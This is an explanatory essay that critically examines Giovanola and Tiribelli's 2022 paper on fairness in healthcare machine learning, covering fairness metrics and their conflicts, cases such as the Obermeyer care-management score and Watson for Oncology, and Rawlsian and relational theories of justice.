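# Giovanola and Tiribelli's "Beyond bias and discrimination": fairness in healthcare machine learning

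## What does fairness usually mean in healthcare machine learning, and what do the authors find wrong with it?

Hospitals and insurers use machine learning, software that learns patterns from past records, to predict which patients will get worse, which can go home early and which need extra help. These algorithms do not work equally well for everyone. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have written a lot about when such systems are fair. Most of this work compares how a system treats protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is restricted.

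Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, think the literature on healthcare machine learning uses too narrow an idea of fairness. Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli are philosophers at the University of Macerata in Italy. *AI & Society* published their paper online on 21 May 2022 and included it in its 2023 volume. Giovanola and Tiribelli's *Correction* (2023) changed only the licence, to open access. They reviewed how writers on AI and moral philosophers use the word "fairness", then argued for their own concept. They ran no experiment. They also report no search terms or selection rules, so the accuracy of their account of the field depends on their reading of the works they cite. They argue that a healthcare algorithm without bias can still be unfair, because fairness also requires real opportunities for everyone, attention to the worst off, and reasons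 that patients can ask for and contest.

### Fairness as the absence of bias

Giovanola and Tiribelli criticize the view that a fair algorithm is one that does not discriminate, and that algorithms discriminate because of some bias in how they are made or used. On this view, a developer who finds and removes the biases has done all that fairness requires. Giovanola and Tiribelli also object that people in the field think of discrimination almost entirely in terms of who gets how much medical care, money or attention, which is the distributive dimension of fairness. They want to add a socio-relational dimension, which concerns whether people relate to one another, and to institutions, as equals.

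For healthcare, Giovanola and Tiribelli rely mostly on a glossary of biases that Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) drew up for doctors in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*. The glossary groups them into four families.

Some biases enter with the design of the model. Suppose doctors have long misdiagnosed depression in one group of patients. A model trained to predict their diagnoses will repeat the mistake, because the diagnoses it learns from are wrong for that group. Other biases come from the training data. A melanoma can be harder to see in a photograph of dark skin, for example, so the photographs contain less information about some patients. Biases also arise when clinicians use a model. If its alarms are false more often for one group, staff may learn to ignore alarms for that group, including the true ones. Still other biases concern how patients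 encounter a model, including whether they have access to it at all, as when it is used in an expensive private practice but not in the clinic where poorer people go.

Giovanola and Tiribelli adopt this list almost unchanged, but they use "automation bias" in two senses. In the glossary, it means that clinicians trust a model too much. A page before they reproduce that definition, they use the term for the large-scale spread of old social prejudices through training data.

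### Three things to equalise

To counter these biases, Rajkomar and colleagues propose three options, which they describe as inspired by principles of distributive justice. One is equal outcomes, which means that patients in protected and other groups should benefit equally from the model. A stronger version also requires any existing health gap between the groups to shrink. They call equal outcomes the most critical aspect of fairness, but it is hard to know in advance whether a model will achieve them.

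Equal performance is easier to check, since it only requires that the model be as accurate for one group as for another. Accuracy can be measured in several ways. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick. A test that compares these numbers across groups is a fairness metric, and which number matters depends on the harm in question. Sensitivity matters if a hospital warning system misses deteriorating Black patients more often, specificity if false alarms send people for needless biopsies, and positive predictive value if staff have started to disregard alerts about one group.

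Equal allocation, also known as demographic parity, requires that groups receive a resource at equal rates, regardless of the model's accuracy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this would let a lender pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, so long as the percentages matched. But equal allocation can be useful when the records reflect unjust decisions. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of emergency heart procedures. If doctors sent too few African American women for the procedure in the past, a model that accurately predicts those decisions will also select too few, and requiring equal rates could correct for that.

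Giovanola and Tiribelli's summary of these options contains a slip. They write "specificity (or equalised odds)", as if the two were the same. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the term, define equalised odds as a condition on both kinds of error. Write Y for the truth (1 if the person is sick), Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the group. Equalised odds then requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

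This condition requires both groups to have the same sensitivity (the y = 1 case) and the same specificity (the y = 0 case). Requiring only the y = 1 case gives the weaker condition that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Rajkomar and colleagues define these conditions correctly, so the error did not come from them. The philosophical argument doesn't depend on the error, but a reader who took the definition from Giovanola and Tiribelli would test for the wrong thing.

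### Why the measures conflict

A model cannot satisfy all the metrics at once. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, with 200 sick in group A and 100 in group B. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, so it meets equalised odds exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 100 |
| Sick people the model flags | 160 | 80 |
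| Healthy people the model flags | 80 | 90 |
| Everyone the model flags | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 67% | 47% |

About two-thirds of flags in group A are correct, but more than half of those in group B are wrong, so a doctor who noticed would have some reason to take group B's flags less seriously. The model would have to cut false alarms in group B from 90 to 40 to raise the share of correct flags there to 67% while still finding 80 of the group's sick members. Specificity in group B would then be about 96%, so the model would no longer satisfy equalised odds, and it would flag only 120 people there, half as many as in group A. Equal allocation, with 240 flags in each group, would instead produce at least 140 false alarms in group B, because only 100 people in that group are sick.

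It is unclear which group has grounds for complaint. Group A gets more flags, so it gets more care if a flag brings extra care. But group B gets more flags relative to its number of sick people, with 1.7 for each sick member compared with 1.2 in group A.

This is a general result. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, explain it to medical readers with a similar example. When the rate of illness differs between two groups, a model can have equal error rates or predictions that mean the same thing for both groups, but not both, unless it predicts perfectly. The result came out of a dispute in criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. The developers replied that a given score meant the same thing for both races, and both claims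 were numerically correct.

Giovanola and Tiribelli state the conflict a little loosely. Their example is a model that is fair in its outcomes but unfair in its allocation, whereas the proven conflicts that Rajkomar and colleagues list are between equalised odds, predictive values and allocation. Patient outcomes are not part of these conflicts, since they also depend on what doctors do next and how well the treatment works. Giovanola and Tiribelli's conclusion is still sound, though limited. Somebody has to choose between the metrics, because the metrics themselves don't determine which one to use.

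The incompatibility result counts against the hope that fairness is a purely technical matter, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim that fairness has a socio-relational dimension. The choice between fairness measures is a moral one, but a distributive principle could settle it, so it does not show that fairness is more than distribution. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) had already tried something like this. It recasts statistical parity, equalised odds, equal accuracy and equal predictive value as special cases of equality of opportunity, a standard idea in the theory of distributive justice.

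### The care-management score and the smoker

Giovanola and Tiribelli return several times to the best-known case in this literature, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined the inputs and outputs of a commercial algorithm in live use, which outsiders rarely see. Health systems across the United States used the algorithm to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

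The researchers then compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 conditions against 3.8. This gap arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

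The study has remained influential. In autumn 2020, Congress wrote to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality about healthcare algorithms. The agency's work led to *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, which rejects the idea that bias is "merely a mechanical or technical issue". In 2026, *Artificial intelligence in public health* still called the study a landmark.

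However, this case is weaker evidence for Giovanola and Tiribelli's thesis than its prominence in their paper suggests. They first describe it correctly, as a wrong use of past spending, but later attribute it to "racial biases in the dataset", which obscures the cause. The problem was that the developers had trained the model to predict the wrong thing, not that the spending figures were wrong. This is label bias, the first entry in the glossary, and the remedy is to choose a better label. So the case shows the bias-removal approach working more or less as its defenders would wish, rather than an algorithm that is free of bias and still unfair.

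Giovanola and Tiribelli give a hypothetical example, for which they cite no study. An American health insurer uses an algorithm whose developers have removed every sensitive trait but kept smoking, which predicts illness and cost. The algorithm classes smokers as people who have chosen to run up medical bills. A smoker therefore pays more for insurance, or goes to the bottom of the waiting list for a subsidised programme on the grounds that she has no financial priority and is less likely to recover. But they point out that smoking is especially common among people living in harsh social and economic conditions, who already struggle to get treatment, so using this seemingly neutral variable adds to the disadvantage of the poor.

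One could answer that this is still bias, with smoking as a proxy for poverty. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a very similar case at the University of Chicago's hospital. A model meant to speed up discharges could have sent case managers to patients from rich, mostly white neighbourhoods, because living in a poor postcode predicted a longer stay. The hospital's data scientists caught the problem with help from its equity committee.

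The smoker example adds the thought that she brought it on herself. Whether that justifies charging her more is a moral question. A fairness metric could show that smokers are over-represented among the poor, but it can't answer that question. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. Their criterion, like others of its kind, uses only the joint statistics of prediction, truth and group, and they prove that these statistics can be identical in situations with different underlying causes, where people might judge fairness differently.

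### What Watson for Oncology did

Giovanola and Tiribelli cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM product, as an example of a model that performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data. They describe it as an image-recognition system for diagnosis that is widely used in China. They say it gave poorer results for Chinese patients than for Western ones because its training data were mainly Western. Their source, *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), does not support this account.

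Watson for Oncology suggested treatments for patients who already had a cancer diagnosis, and did not diagnose anyone from images. A doctor typed in the patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Liu and colleagues studied 182 lung cancer patients, none of them Western, at a hospital in Changsha. The program could not handle 33 of them. For 65.8% of the other 149, its advice agreed with the treatment chosen by the hospital's specialists.

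It does mention a much higher figure, 96.4%, from a conference abstract, which may be where the idea of a comparison came from. But according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, that figure comes from a panel of cancer specialists in India. The same article cites another review, from China, that found 96.9% agreement for lung cancer, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the patients' nationality. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from China, India and South Korea and found 81.5% agreement overall.

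Agreement with local doctors is also different from good results. In most of the disagreements in Changsha, the hospital either gave chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other where Watson recommended giving them together, or used two Chinese drugs in place of the ones Watson recommended. Liu and colleagues estimate that agreement would have reached 93.2% if the program had offered those two alternatives.

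The original point is still partly right. IBM built the program with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, so it reflected American guidelines and habits and can suit other countries badly. But Giovanola and Tiribelli are not a reliable source for the claim that Watson worked worse on Chinese patients. The mistake is in their survey of other people's views, and their own argument doesn't depend on it, but it is a reason to read the survey with some caution.

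### How distributive was the literature?

That caution matters most for their central claim about the field, that its concept of fairness is "purely distributive" and amounts to the absence of bias.

The glossary Giovanola and Tiribelli rely on is already wider than that. Its fourth family includes informed mistrust, where patients from groups that medicine has exploited expect a model to be biased against them, and so avoid care or withhold information. It also includes agency bias, where protected groups have no say in how a model is developed and used, and lack the resources or political influence to protest and force a correction. Rajkomar and colleagues also recommend that representatives of protected groups help set a model's goal and decide whether to launch it. Giovanola and Tiribelli reproduce both glossary entries, which concern power and standing, but group them with the rest as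 sources of unequal treatment. They also associate parity metrics with deleting race and sex from the data, which Rajkomar and colleagues decline to recommend and Hardt and colleagues call ineffective.

Not everyone equated fairness with the absence of bias. Paulus and Kent's 2020 article focuses on the difference. For them, bias is a defect in data or design that makes a model less accurate for some people, while fairness becomes an issue when patients compete for something scarce, such as an organ or a place in intensive care. On that view, an unbiased model can raise a problem of fairness, which is half of what Giovanola and Tiribelli set out to prove, but the problem is still one of distribution.

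The European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines on trustworthy AI gave fairness two dimensions: the just distribution of benefits and costs, and people's ability to challenge decisions made by an AI system or whoever runs it and to obtain "effective redress". Alberto, Alberto and colleagues (2024) quote them in *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature*. The second dimension is quite close to Giovanola and Tiribelli's third demand, and it was published three years before their paper. Even the two quotations that close their survey, that fairness needs ethical reasoning and that treating it as a purely technical problem is a mistake, come from the healthcare literature they are criticising.

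Yet there is evidence for the diagnosis. Alberto and colleagues themselves, a few lines before they quote the Commission, define the fairness of AI as its ability "to be free from bias". Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, reviewed 467 studies and define AI fairness in their glossary as "Absence of AI bias". Of those studies, 93.1% measured fairness by comparing groups, and most of these compared model performance. A 2026 review of AI in emergency departments, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, distinguishes the fairness of a model's predictions from the fairness of the procedures around it and of access to it, and finds that researchers pay most attention to the predictions.

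So "purely distributive" is wrong about what people in the field had written, but it roughly describes what they measure, since nobody in the glossary's tradition has a metric for agency bias. A deeper point also supports Giovanola and Tiribelli, and they could have pressed it harder. Rajkomar and colleagues say mistrust is a problem because mistrustful patients may not receive appropriate care. They do not say whether anything would still be unfair if those patients received care exactly as good as everyone else's but had no voice in the matter and no way to object.

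## Why do they say fairness is more than the absence of discrimination?

Giovanola and Tiribelli think something would still be unfair in that case. They start from what makes discrimination wrong.

Unequal treatment isn't always wrong. For example, a fire brigade that picks recruits for their fitness doesn't wrong the people it turns down. To explain when discrimination is wrong, Giovanola and Tiribelli rely on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who holds that it is wrong when it shows disrespect for people's standing as persons. Stephen Darwall called this kind of respect "recognition respect" in 1977. Everyone is owed it simply for being a person, whereas "appraisal respect" depends on what others think of someone's character. A surgeon who cheats colleagues can lose their appraisal respect but is still owed recognition respect.

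Giovanola and Tiribelli hold that an act can be disrespectful because of its reasons or its consequences. The consequences matter for algorithms because an algorithm can harm a group that its developers never thought about. Discrimination damages fairness both by stopping people from recognising one another as equals and by making an unfair division of goods look legitimate.

So far this shows only that discrimination does two kinds of harm. Ending all discrimination would end both, so the later steps must support the claim that fairness requires more.

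### Two principles from Rawls

For the distributive dimension, they borrow two principles from the American philosopher John Rawls. In his main work, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what rules free and equal people would agree to live under.

Fair equality of opportunity means that two people with similar talent and ambition have the same chance of a good position, whatever their background, as *RAWLSNET* (2021) explains. Formal equality of opportunity only requires that positions go to the best qualified, which does not help a child whose school never gave her the chance to qualify. Even the fair version does not give everyone the same chance, because people's chances still depend on their talents, as Giovanola (2023) points out in *Giustizia sociale*.

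The difference principle allows inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, notes that it differs from most algorithmic fairness measures because it is concerned with how well off people are rather than with the gap between groups. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models for detecting sepsis. One catches 80% of cases among richer patients and 70% among poorer ones, and the other catches 65% in both groups. The hospital would choose the second model under a rule of equal performance but the first under the difference principle, other things being equal, because the first catches more cases among poorer patients.

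Rawls's principle requires institutions to improve the position of the worst off. Giovanola and Tiribelli state it more weakly, as a demand that the overall scheme not "discriminate against" the worst off. That wording is odd in a paper arguing that fairness is more than non-discrimination, and Rawls's own version would support their argument better.

They also leave out Rawls's first principle, equal basic liberties, which takes priority over the other two. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) warns that a system can be statistically fair and still infringe a basic liberty. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) considers the first principle less relevant to typical algorithms, such as those for hiring or insurance premiums. That assumption seems less safe in medicine, where a doctor might use a risk score to decide whether to detain a psychiatric patient.

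### People who chose badly

Luck egalitarians instead think a fair distribution compensates people for bad brute luck, such as an inherited disease, which they can't control. It doesn't compensate them for bad option luck, such as a lost bet, which results from a risk they chose to take. The insurer's algorithm in the smoker example applies a crude version of this view when it treats her illness as something she chose.

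Elizabeth Anderson, Samuel Scheffler and Jonathan Wolff object that this is too harsh, because it would abandon people who end up badly off through their own choices. Giovanola and Tiribelli add that these "negligent victims" would go without help and that other people would also come to see them as lesser citizens.

A luck egalitarian could reply that few smokers choose freely, since smoking is so closely linked to poverty. But that would protect only poor smokers, and rich ones would still be left without help. Another reply is to guarantee everyone a decent minimum of care, however they have behaved. That would leave nobody without help, and it would still be a rule about who gets what. So I don't think the failure of luck egalitarianism "confirms", as Giovanola and Tiribelli say, that fairness goes beyond distribution.

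The point about lesser citizens is stronger. Anderson's 1999 article, *What Is the Point of Equality?*, also contains an argument that would have helped Giovanola and Tiribelli, though they don't use it. It concerns the people whom luck egalitarians do compensate. If a state pays people for being untalented or unattractive, its officials have to tell them why they are getting the money, which insults them even though they receive their full share.

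### Being owed a reason

The component that goes furthest beyond non-discrimination comes from the German philosopher Rainer Forst. In his view, everyone has an equal right to justification, which means that no relations should exist "that cannot be adequately justified towards those involved". The justification must be reciprocal and general. Roughly, nobody may claim a privilege they would deny to others, and the reasons must be ones everyone affected could share. This makes fairness partly a question of power, or of who decides what.

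Patients who get equally good care but have no voice therefore have a complaint. For example, a hospital could treat every patient identically and still refuse to explain its decisions to any of them.

Whether this is a complaint about fairness depends partly on how one uses the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some scholars think fairness is always comparative, so that what people are due depends on how others are treated. If nobody gets a reason, nobody gets less than anyone else, so these scholars might call this a problem of justice instead. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) also uses a narrower concept, in which a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions have equal predictive value across groups, and treats distributive justice as a separate question.

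The everyday use of "unfair" is looser. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* gives the example of a mother who treats her two children equally but never lets them see friends in the evening. The children can call this unfair if all their friends are allowed out, though they are still comparing themselves with others.

### The particular person

All three components express respect for persons as persons, which is the same for everyone. Giovanola and Tiribelli think this leaves out what is particular to each person. They follow Robert Noggle, who argued in 1999 that a person is a rational agent who also has a particular life, with her own psychology, attachments and goals. They add Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", the commitments that give someone's life its meaning.

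Suppose two patients have the same cancer, and the best drug for it may numb their fingers. One of them is a pianist. A doctor who offers both the same drug for the same reasons has respected them equally, but has overlooked how much more numb fingers could matter to the pianist.

Respect for particular individuals affects how people should apply the three components rather than adding a fourth, because the same opportunity or explanation can be useful to one person but useless to another.

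### The companion paper's different list

In the same year, the two philosophers published another version of the argument, *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), about algorithmic decisions in general. It has the same two dimensions and the same two kinds of respect. Both papers name three components of fairness, including fair equality of opportunity and the equal right to justification. The third is the difference principle in the healthcare paper and "fair equality of relationship" in the companion paper.

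The companion paper's abstract does not define fair equality of relationship. The best clue is Giovanola's argument, in a 2023 article, that equal respect calls for fair distribution and relations of equality, while respect for particular individuals calls for civic friendship and social solidarity. People form their commitments and their sense of what is just through ties to others. On that reading, fair equality of relationship requires that people can deal with one another as equals and form the ties that matter to them. An algorithm that sorts people into groups and decides whom they hear from could violate this requirement without depriving anyone of money or care.

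The lists are compatible if neither is complete. Together they give four components, two for each dimension. Hospitals ration scarce resources, so the difference principle is an understandable choice for a paper about them. But each paper presents its three components as the components of fairness, and the healthcare paper doesn't explain the substitution. A change of mind seems unlikely, since the companion paper was online by February 2022, while the healthcare paper was still under review.

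Fair equality of opportunity lets the talented get ahead of the untalented, so without the difference principle the worst off have no special claim. Without equality of relationship, the right to justification is the only part of the account that covers the socio-relational dimension, and people who look down on a patient can still give her a good explanation.

### Do Rawls's principles apply to a single tool?

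Rawls wrote these principles for the "basic structure" of society. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists its parts as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised forms of property, the economic structure and the family. A triage tool in one hospital is none of these. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that researchers are basing their worries on borrowed principles like these, which were not designed for individual actions.

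Fair equality of opportunity is also hard to apply to healthcare. It governs access to advantageous social positions, such as good jobs, and it's unclear what talent and ambition would mean for a place in a care programme. Norman Daniels offered a solution in *Just Health Care* (1985). As Heinrichs (2023) summarises it in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, disease and disability restrict people's opportunities in ways they don't deserve, and justice in healthcare aims to remove those restrictions. Giovanola and Tiribelli mention Daniels only in a footnote, although their argument needs his solution to connect fair equality of opportunity to healthcare.

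The best general reply is Buijsman's argument that a society will not realise the principles if only governments follow them, so they should also apply on a smaller scale, though not to every algorithmic decision. Some Rawls scholars argue similarly about private law. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Freeman describes and largely agrees with a long-standing position that the difference principle should help determine the law of property, contract and torts. An insurance policy is a contract, so even if the insurer's algorithm is not part of the basic structure, the rules about what insurers may do with it plausibly are.

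This reply works better for fair equality of opportunity than for the difference principle. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. Suppose a private clinic uses an algorithm that gives the most nursing time to its worst-off patients. The clinic satisfies the principle among its own patients. But if it hires the extra nurses away from a public clinic in a poor district, the worst-off people in the city get less care.

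Giovanola and Tiribelli's definition refers to the "overall scheme of cooperation and distribution", which a developer working on one product can't see. The difference principle therefore makes more sense as a standard for health policy, including policy on algorithms. For single decisions, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* recommends principles of "local justice" instead.

### How much should an algorithm know about someone?

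Ian Carter developed Darwall's recognition respect into what he calls "opacity respect". People differ in how well they reason, plan and control themselves. If respect depended on these abilities, some people would be owed more of it than others. Carter argues that once people have the basic capacities of a moral agent, others should treat them as opaque, which means not judging how strong their abilities are.

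Giovanola and Tiribelli accept the idea of opacity respect, a ban on looking inside people, and then say that respect for particular individuals means "going beyond" it. But going beyond the ban by looking inside people would violate it.

The best reply is that knowing about someone is different from evaluating her. A hospital may need to know that a patient works nights or can't read its letters, and it can know these things without evaluating her merits. On this reading, opacity respect even supports their view of the smoker, because the insurer's algorithm did evaluate her choices.

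But using more personal detail can easily make treatment less respectful. Heinrichs describes how this happened with NarxCare, an American program for detecting the misuse of prescription drugs. It was meant for law enforcement, but doctors began to consult it before prescribing painkillers. The program treated seeing several doctors, travelling a long way for treatment and paying in cash as signs of abuse, though often they mean only that someone lives far from a specialist or has no insurance. As a result, some people could not get adequate care.

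Giovanola and Tiribelli answer Carter partly by saying that patients should get extra help only if they explicitly ask for it, which leaves them in control of what they reveal. But in the same passage they let an algorithm offer help when it has "properly recognised" the need by itself, which requires drawing conclusions about people who haven't asked. Their answer is much stronger without this exception.

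### Fair procedures with unequal results

Heinrichs's main argument is about procedures. Because people disagree about what justice in healthcare requires, Daniels and James Sabin proposed that they agree on a fair way of making decisions instead. Decision-makers would have to publish their reasons, use only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and allow appeals, and some form of regulation would make sure they did. This is quite close to a right to justification.

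Heinrichs argues that a procedure can rely only on acceptable reasons and still have unintended unequal effects. The example is kidney transplants in the United States, where the original policy tried to get the most years of healthy life out of each donated kidney and so favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Most donors were white, so people of colour received fewer transplants. The policy did not use race, and fair-minded people could accept its aim. A reformed policy that gives less weight to matching can correct the gap, but the transplants then provide fewer years of healthy life overall.

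Heinrichs concludes that decision-makers must also measure how their criteria affect different groups, and that algorithms are well suited to this. It is hard to see how people could accept a reason without knowing its effects on them.

This supports joining the two dimensions, because an adequate justification then has to include facts about distribution. There is also some support in the other direction, since Heinrichs concedes that unequal representation has shaped what researchers think is worth measuring, and suggests that the people concerned should help design the measures.

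But this shows only that each dimension needs the other in practice, not that fairness has two separate parts. Someone who believed fairness was entirely about distribution could accept the whole kidney example and value public reasons only because they help to get the distribution right.

### Could respect be one more thing to distribute?

Such a person could also treat respect itself as a good to distribute. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, set out both sides of this dispute. On one view, which they attribute to Rorty, power, status, dignity and self-respect are goods like any other, so we can compare how much of them people have. If so, the right to justification is one more good to distribute equally, and fairness doesn't need a second dimension.

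Giovanola and Tiribelli don't answer this objection, and some of their own writing counts against them. As Giovanola notes, Rawls treats the social bases of self-respect as the most important primary good, and primary goods are what a just society distributes. They end the healthcare paper by saying that everyone should be given "effective power in knowledge and action".

Researchers have found a way to measure something like this power. Heinrichs discusses work by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues on "algorithmic recourse", meaning what a person would have to do to get a different result from an algorithm, and how hard that would be. They call an algorithm fair at the group level if getting a different result is equally hard for every group.

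Engelmann and Susser, drawing on Iris Marion Young, reply that respect and power exist in how people treat one another, and change as they do so, rather than being things people possess. Recourse, for example, measures what a patient would have to change to get a better score. Those changes could be equally difficult for every group and still be hopelessly difficult for all of them. Recourse also doesn't measure whether the patient can make anyone defend the score.

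A defender of the distributive view could answer that the comparison should include the insurer, which has far more power than any of its patients. I think this is a good answer, and it makes the dispute seem partly about words.

Other theorists try the opposite reduction. Axel Honneth argues that economic injustice is fundamentally a failure to recognise people's contributions. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) applies Anderson's relational equality to algorithms that assess defendants before trial. On that approach, people need certain basic capabilities to relate as equals, so a theory that starts from relationships also has implications for distribution.

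Engelmann and Susser don't claim to settle the matter, but they favour Nancy Fraser's theory, which keeps both dimensions. Fraser's standard is that all adults should be able to interact as peers. To do so, they need enough resources and institutions that don't treat people like them as inferior. A Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop is treated as inferior despite having enough money. Workers who lose their jobs because a company moves production abroad may suffer an economic injustice even though nobody thinks less of their work.

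Giovanola and Tiribelli don't discuss Fraser, but her standard would help their argument. It explains why the two dimensions belong together, and it gives them a test they lack. They say that people's ground projects deserve respect, but they don't say what to do about a project that depends on subordinating others. Fraser rejects any claim to recognition that would stop other people from taking part as equals.

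The distributive view may still be able to describe everything Fraser does, so I don't think Giovanola and Tiribelli have shown that fairness must have two dimensions. Their practical complaint holds either way. The usual fairness metrics compare groups of patients, so they show no difference when no patient can challenge a decision.

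## What would a healthcare algorithm have to do to be fair on their account?

Giovanola and Tiribelli derive practical demands from each of their three components of fairness. They offer no formula, software or test, so anyone building an algorithm to their standard would have to work out much of the detail. They begin with distribution, and with what patient information an algorithm should have.

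### Keeping race, sex and age in the data

Giovanola and Tiribelli would keep the sensitive traits that developers sometimes delete to make an algorithm fair, partly for accuracy. Some drugs work differently in women and men, so a model without data on a patient's sex can get the treatment wrong. They also want separate auditing algorithms to find and correct bias in the main one, and these can't compare groups without data on who belongs to them. Obermeyer's team could find the gap in the care-management score only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. European law now makes such audits somewhat easier. The July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

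Besides auditing, which only corrects the model, Giovanola and Tiribelli want algorithms to reduce social disadvantages that would exist even if the model were perfect. Sensitive traits would serve as "decisional nodes", points where the system checks whether someone may need a compensatory tool, such as extra support or an additional health service.

One of their own examples, a heart-failure score from the American Heart Association, complicates this. They cite it as a flawed machine-learning algorithm that rated Black patients as needing less care, but it is simple enough to add up by hand. Their source, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), surveys medical formulas that adjust their results for race. The score estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital from seven facts, including age, blood pressure and race, and adds three points for anyone who isn't Black.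 A Black patient therefore appears to be in less danger than a non-Black patient with the same test results. Doctors can use the score to decide whom to refer to a cardiologist, so it could direct care away from Black patients. The association gave no reason for the adjustment.

Vyas and colleagues don't show that the score caused this harm. They mention a 2019 study of a Boston emergency department, which found that Black and Latino patients with heart failure were less likely than white patients to be admitted to the cardiology service, but it didn't test the score. Still, the problem they describe comes from including race in the score, and removing race would have helped.

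So it matters whether the algorithm uses race as a predictor, which changes its estimate of how ill someone is, or as a prompt to offer help, which leaves the estimate unchanged. A hospital could drop the three points and still use its records on race to notice that few Black patients were reaching a cardiologist, and offer them help with referrals. The idea of decisional nodes fits this second use, while the argument from accuracy supports using race as a predictor. Giovanola and Tiribelli don't separate the two uses.

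Accuracy alone is a weak reason to use race as a predictor. A calculator for heart surgeons in the United States estimates the risk of death in a bypass operation at 0.492% for a low-risk white patient and 0.586% for an otherwise identical Black patient. The difference reflects actual outcomes, but the developers admit they don't know its cause, and a surgeon who sees the higher figure may decide not to operate. Black patients could thus lose care both from one formula that lowers their estimated risk and from another that raises it. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, but its developers left out marital status and type of insurance, which also correlated with success in the underlying study.

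Vyas and colleagues suggest asking whether a race adjustment is likely to relieve or worsen existing inequities. Medicine has since moved away from many of these adjustments. One widely used kidney equation multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and may have delayed transplants. Some hospitals had dropped this adjustment by 2020, and in 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended an equation without race. Harvard Health's *Are you at risk for heart failure?* describes newer equations, called PREVENT, that also leave race out. They estimate the risk of developing heart failure, whereas the score that Giovanola and Tiribelli cite is for patients already in hospital with it. Hospitals can still record race to audit their algorithms or to decide where to offer help.

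### What the difference principle adds

An invented example shows how the difference principle could guide that help. Groups A and B each have 100 patients, and every patient has an appointment. Without support, 90 patients in group A and 50 in group B would attend. The hospital has 40 slots for support, such as a lift or a reminder call, and each slot prevents one missed appointment.

| | Group A attends | Group B attends | Total visits |
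|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 90% | 50% | 140 |
| Twenty slots each | 100% | 70% | 170 |
| All forty to group B | 90% | 90% | 180 |

An equal split wastes ten slots, because only ten people in group A need one. The usual way to write the difference principle as a rule for such choices is called maximin. If P is the set of possible policies and u_g(p) is how well group g does under policy p, the rule is to choose

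p* = arg max over p in P of [ min over g of u_g(p) ].

The hospital picks the policy under which the worse-off group does best. The worse-off group's figure is 70% if the forty slots are split equally and 90% if they all go to group B, so the hospital gives them all to group B.

A hospital that only wanted the most attended appointments would make the same choice here. The two rules differ if support works less well in group B. Suppose patients there live further away, so a slot prevents a missed appointment only half the time. The hospital would then get the most attended appointments by giving ten slots to group A and thirty to group B, for attendance of 100% and 65%. Maximin still gives all forty to group B, for 90% and 70%. This raises attendance in the worse-off group by five percentage points, but the hospital loses five attended appointments overall. Giovanola and Tiribelli ask for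 "specific attention" to the least advantaged, but they don't say how large a loss elsewhere this would justify.

Someone also has to choose the groups and what to measure. Attendance is only a stand-in for health. A maximin rule protects only the groups that someone has listed, and an average for group B can hide people within it who do much worse. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), identifies cases where constraints meant to make decisions fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

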